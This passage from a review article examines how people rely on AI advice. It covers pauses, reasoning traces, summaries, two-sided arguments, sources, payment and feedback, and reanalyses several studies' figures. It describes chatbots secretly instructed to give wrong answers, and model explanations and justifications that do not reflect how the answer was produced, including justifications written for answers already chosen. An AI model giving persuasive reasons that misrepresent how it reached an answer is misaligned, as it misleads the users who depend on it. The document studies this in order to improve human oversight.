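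No version of the experiment paused people on every question, so it doesn't show whether pausing them only when their trust is high works better. The study did make this comparison for counter-explanations, which are short texts on why the AI might be wrong, and they generally helped more when people saw them only at moments of high trust. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people pay less attention to counter-explanations that always appear, and the same could be true of pauses. The pause may also have changed people's later trust ratings, so the moments of high trust may not be fully comparable between the groups.

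A real system would also need to estimate how much a person trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to do this using information such as the AI's recent accuracy, but could not reliably identify when trust was high. High trust can also be justified. If the AI is much better at the task than the user, the pause would mostly interrupt people who are right to follow its advice.

### When stopping to think is enough

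A forcing function that only makes people rely less on AI helps if their own judgement is better than the AI's. In the diabetes experiment, someone who ignored the AI on randomly chosen questions would have replaced advice that was right 77.5% of the time with their own judgement, which was right 65% of the time. When the AI is more accurate than they are, people have to recognise which of its answers are wrong to benefit from relying on it less.

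Experiments with simulated AI can make catching its mistakes look easier than it is. In the science experiment, the researchers chose at random which questions the AI got wrong, so people working alone were probably about as accurate on those questions as on the others, where they were right 67% of the time. The diabetes experiment used a working AI model, and people were right on only 42% of the questions it got wrong. If real AI systems tend to fail on questions that people also find hard, forcing functions will help less outside the lab than experiments with scripted mistakes suggest.

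People can also catch a mistake only if it is visible in the case in front of them. A photograph can reveal a missing portion of rice, and comparing a plan with its task can reveal a false assumption. But a single psychiatric case doesn't show whether the AI would have advised differently on a similar patient. People might notice such a bias if they saw the two patients side by side, but a pause doesn't give them that comparison.

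The wording of a prompt matters most when people could find the mistake but don't know where to look. SLOW used the same four prompts for every case, whether the difficulty was a hasty diagnosis or a misunderstanding of statistics. The assumptions prompt directed people to a particular step in the plan, which may be why it did better than the what-if prompt. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways to conclude that specific prompts work better than general ones.

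A more direct test would keep the task and forcing function the same and vary only the AI's mistakes. Some would be visible to anyone who looked, and others would take specialist knowledge to notice. If the forcing function reduced overreliance only for the visible mistakes, this would suggest that people need more knowledge or better evidence, not just more time to think.

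## Showing a chatbot's reasoning to people who cannot check the answer

People often ask chatbots questions they couldn't answer themselves. If they can't check the answer either, they may have to judge it by the reasons the chatbot gives.

### Traces, summaries and justifications

Many language models now write a reasoning trace before they answer. This gives the model working space and usually makes the final answer more accurate. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often don't see the full trace. They may see a summary written by a smaller model, or just a label such as "planning" or "analysing". A model can also write a justification after it has settled on an answer.

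The trace, the summary and the justification can look quite different. In one example, the trace for a calculus problem begins with a shortcut, followed by a check of whether the shortcut is valid, the calculation and remarks about the output format. The summary gives the shortcut and the result but leaves out the check. The justification is a tidy, textbook-style derivation.

A reasoning trace, a summary of it, and a justification written afterward don't have to reflect how the model produced the answer. The trace comes before the answer and can influence it, but researchers have found that it may leave out things that affected the result. A summary leaves out more. A justification is based on the answer, and a different model may have written it.

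*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the model's computation, plausible if people find it coherent, and useful if it helps them reach their goal. An unfaithful explanation can still be useful to someone who can check it, as they could check a route through a maze. People who can't check it have to rely on how plausible it seems.

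### Eight exam problems

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared these kinds of text using maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering institutes. The participants were high-school graduates, who would know the basics but probably couldn't solve problems this hard. Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model whose full traces are public. Four answers were right and four were wrong.

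There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers, and the others also saw one of the following:

- the full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini, in fewer than 250 words
- an argument that the answer was right, written by another model, DeepSeek V3
- arguments from DeepSeek V3 that the answer might be right and that it might be wrong.

Participants said whether they thought each answer was right, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement on top of a $3 payment.

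The paper reports how many answers each group accepted in total and how many of the right answers it accepted. Since half of the answers were right, the total is the average of the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. Therefore

acceptance of wrong answers = 2 × (share of all answers accepted) − acceptance of right answers

With the full trace, for example, people accepted 64.5% of all answers and 76% of the right ones, so they accepted 53% of the wrong ones. The table gives the result for each group, with differences calculated before rounding.

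| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 54% | 7 points |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 53% | 23 points |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 12 points |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 57% | 18 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

Another table in the paper lists both acceptance rates directly, and they differ from the rates given here by less than two points. In that table, the gap between the two rates is 21 points for both the trace and the two-sided arguments.

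### Did the traces mislead people?

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a trace accepted 15 points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same share of the wrong ones. They judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, exactly the same as people who saw two-sided arguments. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces, like one-sided arguments, persuade people to accept answers whether they are right or wrong, and that only two-sided arguments made people better at telling the two apart.

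The one-sided argument fits the conclusion slightly better, because people who saw it accepted more wrong answers. But acceptance rose by only 3 points for wrong answers, compared with 14 for right answers.

"False trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47%, and between 41% and 44% in the other groups. This contradicts the paper's claim that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust, and the results include no significance tests. False trust can also fall when people accept more wrong answers. With the one-sided argument, people accepted slightly more wrong answers, but false trust fell because they accepted many more right ones.

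People accepted about half of the wrong answers even when they could read the whole reasoning trace. The traces didn't help people reject wrong answers, but they don't seem to have led people to accept more of them.

The experiment is too small to settle which format is best. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. Even if every judgement were independent, the margin of error for a difference between two groups would be about 14 points, so the 7-point drop with two-sided arguments could easily be due to chance. The roughly 16-point increase in discrimination with the trace has a margin of about 19 points. The true margins are probably wider, because each person judged several answers.

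Among people who said they couldn't solve a problem, those shown the reasoning trace judged 58.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 56.7% for those shown two-sided arguments and 46.7% for those shown only the answer. People who thought they might solve the problem with more time judged answers most accurately when shown the two-sided arguments. These subgroups are even smaller, so the ranking of the formats within them means little.

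Acceptance of right and wrong answers did not rise by similar amounts, which suggests that people got some information from the content of the reasoning and were not responding only to its presence. Perhaps the reasoning for wrong answers looked more confused. Participants' ratings weakly support this. After each judgement, they said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The published figures imply that 56% of the reasoning traces they called unhelpful led to wrong answers, compared with 45% of those they called helpful. But people may also have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

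People were poor judges of where the reasoning came from. A second model had written the one-sided arguments without seeing how the first one solved the problem, yet people said that 83% of these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% of the traces.

### What the case against an answer adds

DeepSeek V3 wrote the two-sided arguments without being told whether the answer was right. In the published example, the answer is right, and the case against it lists mistakes someone could make on such a problem, such as forgetting to halve a result, without pointing to any of them in the solution. A reader who can't do the calculation can't tell whether the solution contains these mistakes.

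Adding the argument against an answer may therefore mostly make people more cautious about accepting any answer, right or wrong. People who saw both sides accepted wrong answers less often than people who saw only the argument in favour, by 10 percentage points, but they also accepted right answers less often, by 7 points. Bansal and colleagues had found something similar using reviews with highlighted text. Showing the case for a second answer reduced agreement with the AI but didn't make people significantly more accurate.

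As with forcing functions, whether the warning does more good than harm depends on how often the AI is right. If these rates held and the AI were right less than about 58% of the time, people would judge more accurately after seeing both sides than after seeing only the argument in favour. This figure is unreliable because the groups were small.

### Step-by-step reasoning that people can check

Reasoning is more useful to people who can follow each step. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 people much easier problems, including school arithmetic, logic puzzles and factual questions that came with the relevant passages. GPT-5 wrote solutions in six formats, and the solutions averaged fewer than four steps. The researchers planted a mistake in some solutions and asked participants to find it.

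With plain step-by-step text, people found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported a mistake in 7.7% of the sound solutions. When the solution began with a plan and then carried it out, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%. But slightly more people preferred the format with a plan (26%, versus 22% for plain steps).

Each person saw each format only once in this task, so each percentage comes from about 25 judgements. Participants also knew they were looking for mistakes. Even so, the result shows that people can use an AI's reasoning to catch errors when the steps are short and familiar.

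### Longer explanations and confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether a longer explanation makes people more confident in an answer. Across three experiments, 179 people estimated the probability that a chatbot's answer was right. Some answered trivia questions and others answered multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects. The researchers expected that most people would not know enough to answer the multiple-choice questions alone. The chatbot answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models.

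Each answer came with a long explanation, a short one or just a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The researchers also varied how sure the chatbot sounded.

People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations than with none. The researchers measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. People averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and a statistical comparison favoured no real difference.

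The low scores are partly due to the study's design. Each question appeared with confident, hesitant and intermediate wording, whatever the model's confidence, so the wording gave people no reliable information. In separate experiments with the models' ordinary explanations, people scored about 0.6, while the models' internal probabilities for the same answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that people couldn't get from the text.

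The extra confidence doesn't prove that people used length as a shortcut, since they may have read the additional claims and found them convincing.

The researchers also estimated the effect of matching a chatbot's wording to its internal confidence. They kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording happened to match, and did not test such a chatbot. In this selected data, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. As on the law-school test, people who doubted the AI's answer still had to find the right one. Across these experiments, people who rejected the AI's choice were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions.

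### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues measured whether people adopt an AI's answer when it comes with an explanation, links to sources, or both. They asked 308 people eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The AI answered half of the questions correctly. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web, and they never learned whether an answer was right.

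The researchers created the explanations by giving ChatGPT an answer and asking why it was correct, even when it was wrong. Every explanation therefore justified an answer that had already been chosen.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

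People who saw only the answer agreed with the AI more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is because the researchers chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible.

Explanations increased people's agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by 5, but the researchers don't report the difference between these increases as significant. Explanations also made people less likely to write a follow-up question they would like to ask. When the AI gave a wrong answer without sources, 28% of people who saw an explanation wrote one, compared with 65% of those who didn't see an explanation.

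Sources, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, a significant difference. The links generally led to accurate pages, so people could use them to check the answers. But people opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who didn't. People chose whether to click, so the links may not account for all of this difference.

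Many participants also used the presence of links as a shortcut for judging the answer. When the AI's answer was right but had no explanation, adding links raised people's rating of how well the AI had justified it from 2.6 to 4.5 out of 7, although most people didn't open them. Links to irrelevant pages might have a similar effect on people who never open them. Clicking is probably even rarer in everyday use. Lack and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 1% of people who saw one of Google's AI summaries clicked on a source.

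Kim and colleagues also looked at explanations that contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it didn't. A reader needs no knowledge of Brazil to catch this error, and some participants said they had noticed it.

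But these contradictions happened to appear in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. The researchers did not plant them, so the questions themselves may explain some of the difference. Even if the contradictions did make people more sceptical, most people still accepted an answer that the explanation disproved.

### Missing steps and a confident tone

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in explanations of moral judgements, a task where people can't look up the right answer. Each of 800 participants saw a picture and a description of a situation, along with an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and its step-by-step reasoning. Some explanations were sound, while others left out an important step, contradicted themselves or included an invented detail.

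Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error. They then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and said whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

| Explanation | Said there was an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 16% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

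Participants noticed most of the contradictions and invented details but missed most of the omissions. A reader has to work out what should have been there to notice an omission. Some participants may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to mention. Omissions seem to be common in practice. GPT-5.2 found at least one in more than half of the explanations the researchers had it examine, which came from six models.

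Asking people about errors probably made them read more carefully than usual, so detection rates are likely lower in ordinary use.

According to the paper, people often trust a system because they agree with its verdict, regardless of flaws in the reasoning. Agreement and trust were closely related (r = 0.82), but the table shows that trust also fell by about a point when the explanation contradicted itself or contained an invented detail. Among people who saw a flawed explanation, those who reported an error rated their trust at 1.99 on average, while those who missed it rated it at 3.12, almost as high as for sound explanations. This is a correlation, so some people may have looked for errors because they already distrusted the verdict. But it suggests that many people would trust a flawed explanation less if they noticed the flaw.

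The researchers also varied the tone of the explanations, using phrases such as "might" and "perhaps" in some and "clearly" or "without doubt" in others. People reported an error in 50% of the cautious explanations, 47% of the neutral ones and 41% of the confident ones. Tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust.

Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes people examine the reasoning less. But the error-reporting rates for each tone appear to include sound explanations, because people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed ones on average, well above the rate for any tone. A confident tone may have made people less willing to report errors at all, even in sound reasoning. That reluctance would still be a problem when an explanation is wrong, but it isn't the same as becoming worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

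### Should chatbots stop giving reasons?

Lack and colleagues argue that people should be actively discouraged from asking AI models to give users reasons for their answers. A reasoning trace is not a reliable account of how the model reached its answer, but phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the model seem to think like a person. Lack and colleagues argue that people defer to the model when they also see it as more knowledgeable or objective than themselves. The model's reasons can then replace their own assessment of the evidence rather than add to it. In one study the paper cites, some clinicians who saw an explanation that conflicted with medical facts assumed the model knew something they didn't.

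The authors also argue that more faithful traces would not solve the problem, because a faithful account of a mistake can still persuade people. They compare AI to drugs, which doctors can prescribe without knowing exactly how they work if good trials show they help. Their conclusion takes a softer position than their abstract, recommending limits on user-facing reasoning in high-stakes settings until researchers can show that it is faithful and useful and that it helps people reject wrong answers.

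The experiments above give them some support. None of the one-sided explanations clearly helped people reject wrong answers, and those in the yes-or-no experiment made people accept more wrong answers. Long explanations raised confidence without helping people identify the right answers.

But this standard ignores the right answers that people reject when they see no reasons. In the exam experiment, people accepted 61% of the right answers without reasons and about 75% with either a trace or a one-sided argument. Rejecting good advice can also harm a patient. If people accept more right answers and the same number of wrong ones, the reasons have helped, even though they don't meet the standard of making people reject more mistakes.

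The reasoning traces in the exam experiment sounded more human than the one-sided arguments. The traces contained remarks such as "But wait", while the arguments read more like textbook solutions. People accepted about as many answers with the traces as with the arguments, and found the traces less helpful. These results don't suggest that human-sounding reasoning is especially persuasive, but the experiment didn't test this directly, since the two kinds of text also differed in length and content.

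The comparison with drugs is more convincing. If the acceptance rates in the exam experiment held for an AI that is right 80% of the time, people who read the reasoning trace would correctly judge about 70% of its answers, and people who saw only the answer would correctly judge 58%. Both groups would do worse than someone who accepted every answer, who would be right 80% of the time. Knowing how often the AI is right on similar questions may be more useful than any of these explanations to a person who can't check individual answers.

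When even a rare mistake would be serious, someone with the right expertise still has to check each answer, and may need the AI's reasoning to do it. For example, a pharmacist checking a dose can use the AI's calculation, even if it would mean little to the patient.

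## Payment and feedback as ways to raise effort

Payment and feedback can give people a better reason to check an AI's answers without any change to the interface. In the maze experiments, a larger bonus made people accept fewer wrong answers. Other researchers have tried telling people after each answer whether they were right, or paying them to look for a particular kind of mistake.

### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

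In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three preregistered experiments with a total of 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. Participants solved seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind at once. *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task* gives the best-known example, in which a bat and a ball cost €1.10 together and the bat costs €1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost €1.10 and the total would be €1.20.

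Participants with AI access could ask the chatbot GPT-4o about each puzzle or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people delegate part of a task but keep thinking about the result.

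In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could ask the chatbot for help. The second group asked it about just over half of the puzzles, and followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The table shows accuracy in this experiment and the third on all the puzzles, including those people didn't ask about.

| | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
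| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People with access to the chatbot were also about 12 points more confident in their answers (77.0% against 65.3%). Some of the extra confidence was justified, but they were only about 5 points more accurate than people working alone (about 51% against 46%), averaged over cases where the chatbot's advice was right and cases where it was wrong.

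### How many people surrendered?

The 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), Shaw says that people working alone generally give either the right answer or the intuitive wrong one. The figure therefore counts people as having surrendered even if they had already settled on the intuitive answer of 10 cents before seeing the chatbot give it.

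Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points over all puzzles, but people asked for advice on only 52.8% of them. If having the chatbot made no difference when people didn't ask, a rough estimate from these figures is that wrong advice led to about 27 fewer right answers per 100 puzzles they asked about (14.3 / 0.528). People followed the wrong advice on about 80 of those 100, so they would probably have gotten most of those 80 wrong without it.

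It was also reasonable for participants to follow the chatbot, since they didn't know it was wrong half the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice.

The chatbot gave a short explanation with every answer, and no group saw the answers alone. The experiments therefore show that people accept many wrong answers from a chatbot that gives explanations, but not that the explanations cause them to do so.

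### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, time pressure lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Time pressure did not make people rely on the chatbot more. They consulted it on 50% of puzzles, compared with 54% without a time limit, and followed its wrong answers about equally often (72% and 75%).

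Under time pressure, the chatbot's advice helped people only when it was correct. Those who used the chatbot at least twice answered correctly 71.3% of the time when it was right and 12.1% of the time when it was wrong.

The third experiment had 450 participants. Some earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned at once whether each answer was right. Among people who consulted the chatbot, acceptance of its wrong answers fell from 80.0% to 57.7%, while acceptance of its right ones rose from 87.6% to 92.2%. The gap between the two rates, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, grew from about 8 percentage points to 35. Most remedies that reduced overreliance in earlier experiments also seemed to make people reject some good advice, but payment combined with feedback didn't.

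But people also got much better at solving the puzzles without AI. Their accuracy rose by 22 points, perhaps because feedback taught them that the obvious answer was wrong. Anyone who can solve a puzzle will accept the right answer and reject the wrong one, even without reading the chatbot's explanation. So people may have become better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones because they thought more about the puzzles, rather than because they read the explanations more closely.

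By another measure, there is no sign that payment and feedback made a wrong chatbot less harmful. Without payment or feedback, people were 12 points less accurate with a wrong chatbot than with no AI. With both, they were 19 points less accurate. The difference between these two losses could be due to chance, since each person solved only one puzzle without AI.

### Who followed the wrong answers

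People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's mistakes. Shaw and Nave pooled the experiments and looked at puzzles where people asked the chatbot and the chatbot gave a wrong answer. The odds of following that answer, rather than rejecting it and finding the right one, were 4.4 times as high for someone one standard deviation higher in trust, and about half as high for someone one standard deviation higher in Need for Cognition.

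These are correlations, and participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so the experience may have affected their ratings. Need for Cognition also seems to have protected people partly by making them less likely to consult the chatbot. In the first experiment, people who enjoy thinking asked it less often, but once they had asked, they were not significantly less likely to follow its advice.

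### Payment without feedback

Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so we can't tell from their experiment which of the two helped. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested payment alone. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because their AI nearly always got these wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In the paid groups, they earned $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one, and lost nothing for declining.

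The table shows the results of an experiment with 843 people. The paid groups saw a reminder of these rules with every question.

| | No AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI available, unpaid | AI available, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |

With money at stake, people asked the AI about fewer questions (4.5 of the six instead of 5.3) and gave more right answers. But most still answered questions they should have skipped. These averages imply that people with AI lost about 36 cents over six questions, while people without it lost about 3 cents. The experiment can't show whether payment made people more selective, because the AI gave almost no good advice that they could have rejected.

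The fact-checking study *Human-AI Complementarity* tested a bonus equal to an hour's pay for getting at least 80% of ratings right. On claims the AI had misjudged, the bonus raised the accuracy of people working without AI from 61.4% to 67.1% (p = 0.049). But people who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse on these claims than people without AI, even when both groups could earn the bonus.

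The bonus also seems to have slowed people down, so they may have tried harder without becoming more accurate. A mistaken argument about a factual claim can still seem convincing after a longer look, unlike a bad route through a maze. The bonus may also have been a weak incentive for people who expected to score far above or below 80%.

### Feedback and the choice of whom to trust

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied feedback separately. Participants answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

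When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they relied on a consistently helpful chatbot 67% of the time and on a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the helpful chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. They evidently couldn't tell from the conversations alone which chatbot was better.

Feedback had this effect even without payment in the first experiment, where students received only course credit. But it mostly taught people how much to trust a particular chatbot, which is less useful for spotting the occasional mistake by a usually accurate AI. Jones and colleagues found little evidence that true claims were more persuasive than false ones, except when people were already very confident in their own answers.

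### Paying people to look for bias

A bonus can also direct people's attention to a specific problem. In *Bias in Algorithm‐Assisted Decision‐Making* (*Journal of Applied Social Psychology*), Li and Fan draw on the role of motivation in the elaboration likelihood model. They paid people to find and correct an algorithm's biased predictions. In their first experiment, this reduced bias compared with a control group without making the final predictions less accurate.

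Their second experiment compared payment for correcting bias with payment for accuracy. The advantage of paying people to correct bias depended on Need for Cognition, with high scorers reducing bias more. This only partly fits the model. If money simply supplied the motivation that some people lack, those who don't enjoy thinking should have gained the most. Perhaps finding bias takes sustained effort that a bonus alone doesn't make attractive.

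The two payments differ in what they make people look for, as well as in how hard they make people try. Payment tied to bias directs attention to how an algorithm treats two groups, a comparison that someone paid for accuracy may never think to make. An accurate algorithm can still be biased, so a person paid only for accuracy may have little reason to correct the bias.

### Paying people to answer without AI

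Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that ordinary payment for accuracy makes it sensible to accept AI advice even when one's own judgement is slightly better, because thinking takes effort. In their model, a bonus for a right answer reached alone removes this problem when

bonus = cost of the effort / chance of answering correctly alone

If the effort is worth 2p to someone who is right half the time, the bonus should be 4p.

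In a test of this idea, 180 people identified objects in distorted pictures under a five-minute limit. All saw the AI's answer and its confidence, but no explanation. One group earned 6p for each right answer. A second earned 3p, plus 3p for choosing to solve the picture themselves. A third earned 3p, plus 6p for solving it themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

| | Accuracy only | Bonus on every picture | Bonus when AI confidence was low |
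|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accepted it directly where the AI did better than people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

People who could earn a bonus on every picture often chose the option to solve it themselves but then entered the AI's answer. One participant admitted doing this for the money even when the AI seemed right. The measured fall in reliance therefore overstates how much independent thinking the bonus produced.

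Holstein and colleagues conclude that the targeted bonus improved accuracy and the general one reduced it, and they report both differences as highly significant. But each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which could easily arise by chance with 60 people in each group. The targeted bonus also increased mental workload, and people finished fewer pictures.

### Is "System 3" a new idea?

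Shaw and Nave propose that AI has become a third system of thought, "System 3", alongside the fast and slow thinking of dual-process theory. A sceptic could reply that "System 3" is a new name for automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. Researchers had already studied this bias in older, non-AI systems in settings such as aviation.

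Shaw and Nave answer that automation bias refers to particular errors, whereas cognitive surrender means giving up one's own reasoning. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave adds that people adopt the AI's decision without realising it. But the experiments didn't measure whether people had given up their own reasoning or realised they were adopting the AI's decision. Shaw and Nave counted every wrong answer that matched the chatbot's as surrender, whether the person had copied it, made the same mistake alone, or read the explanation and found it convincing. The results therefore fit cognitive surrender and automation bias equally well.

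### Feedback at work

Researchers can easily give immediate feedback in an experiment because they already know the answers. At work, people ask an AI when they don't already know the answer, and a doctor may not learn whether a diagnosis was right until weeks later, if ever. Few employers pay a bonus for each correct decision, as these experiments did.

Holstein and colleagues think bonuses would be most practical in medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where organisations record individual decisions and can often check them later. An employer could also mix cases with known answers into ordinary work and give feedback on them. Jones and colleagues' results suggest this should help people learn how far to trust the AI, provided the test cases are as hard for the AI as the real ones. If they are easier, the feedback will teach people to trust the AI too much.
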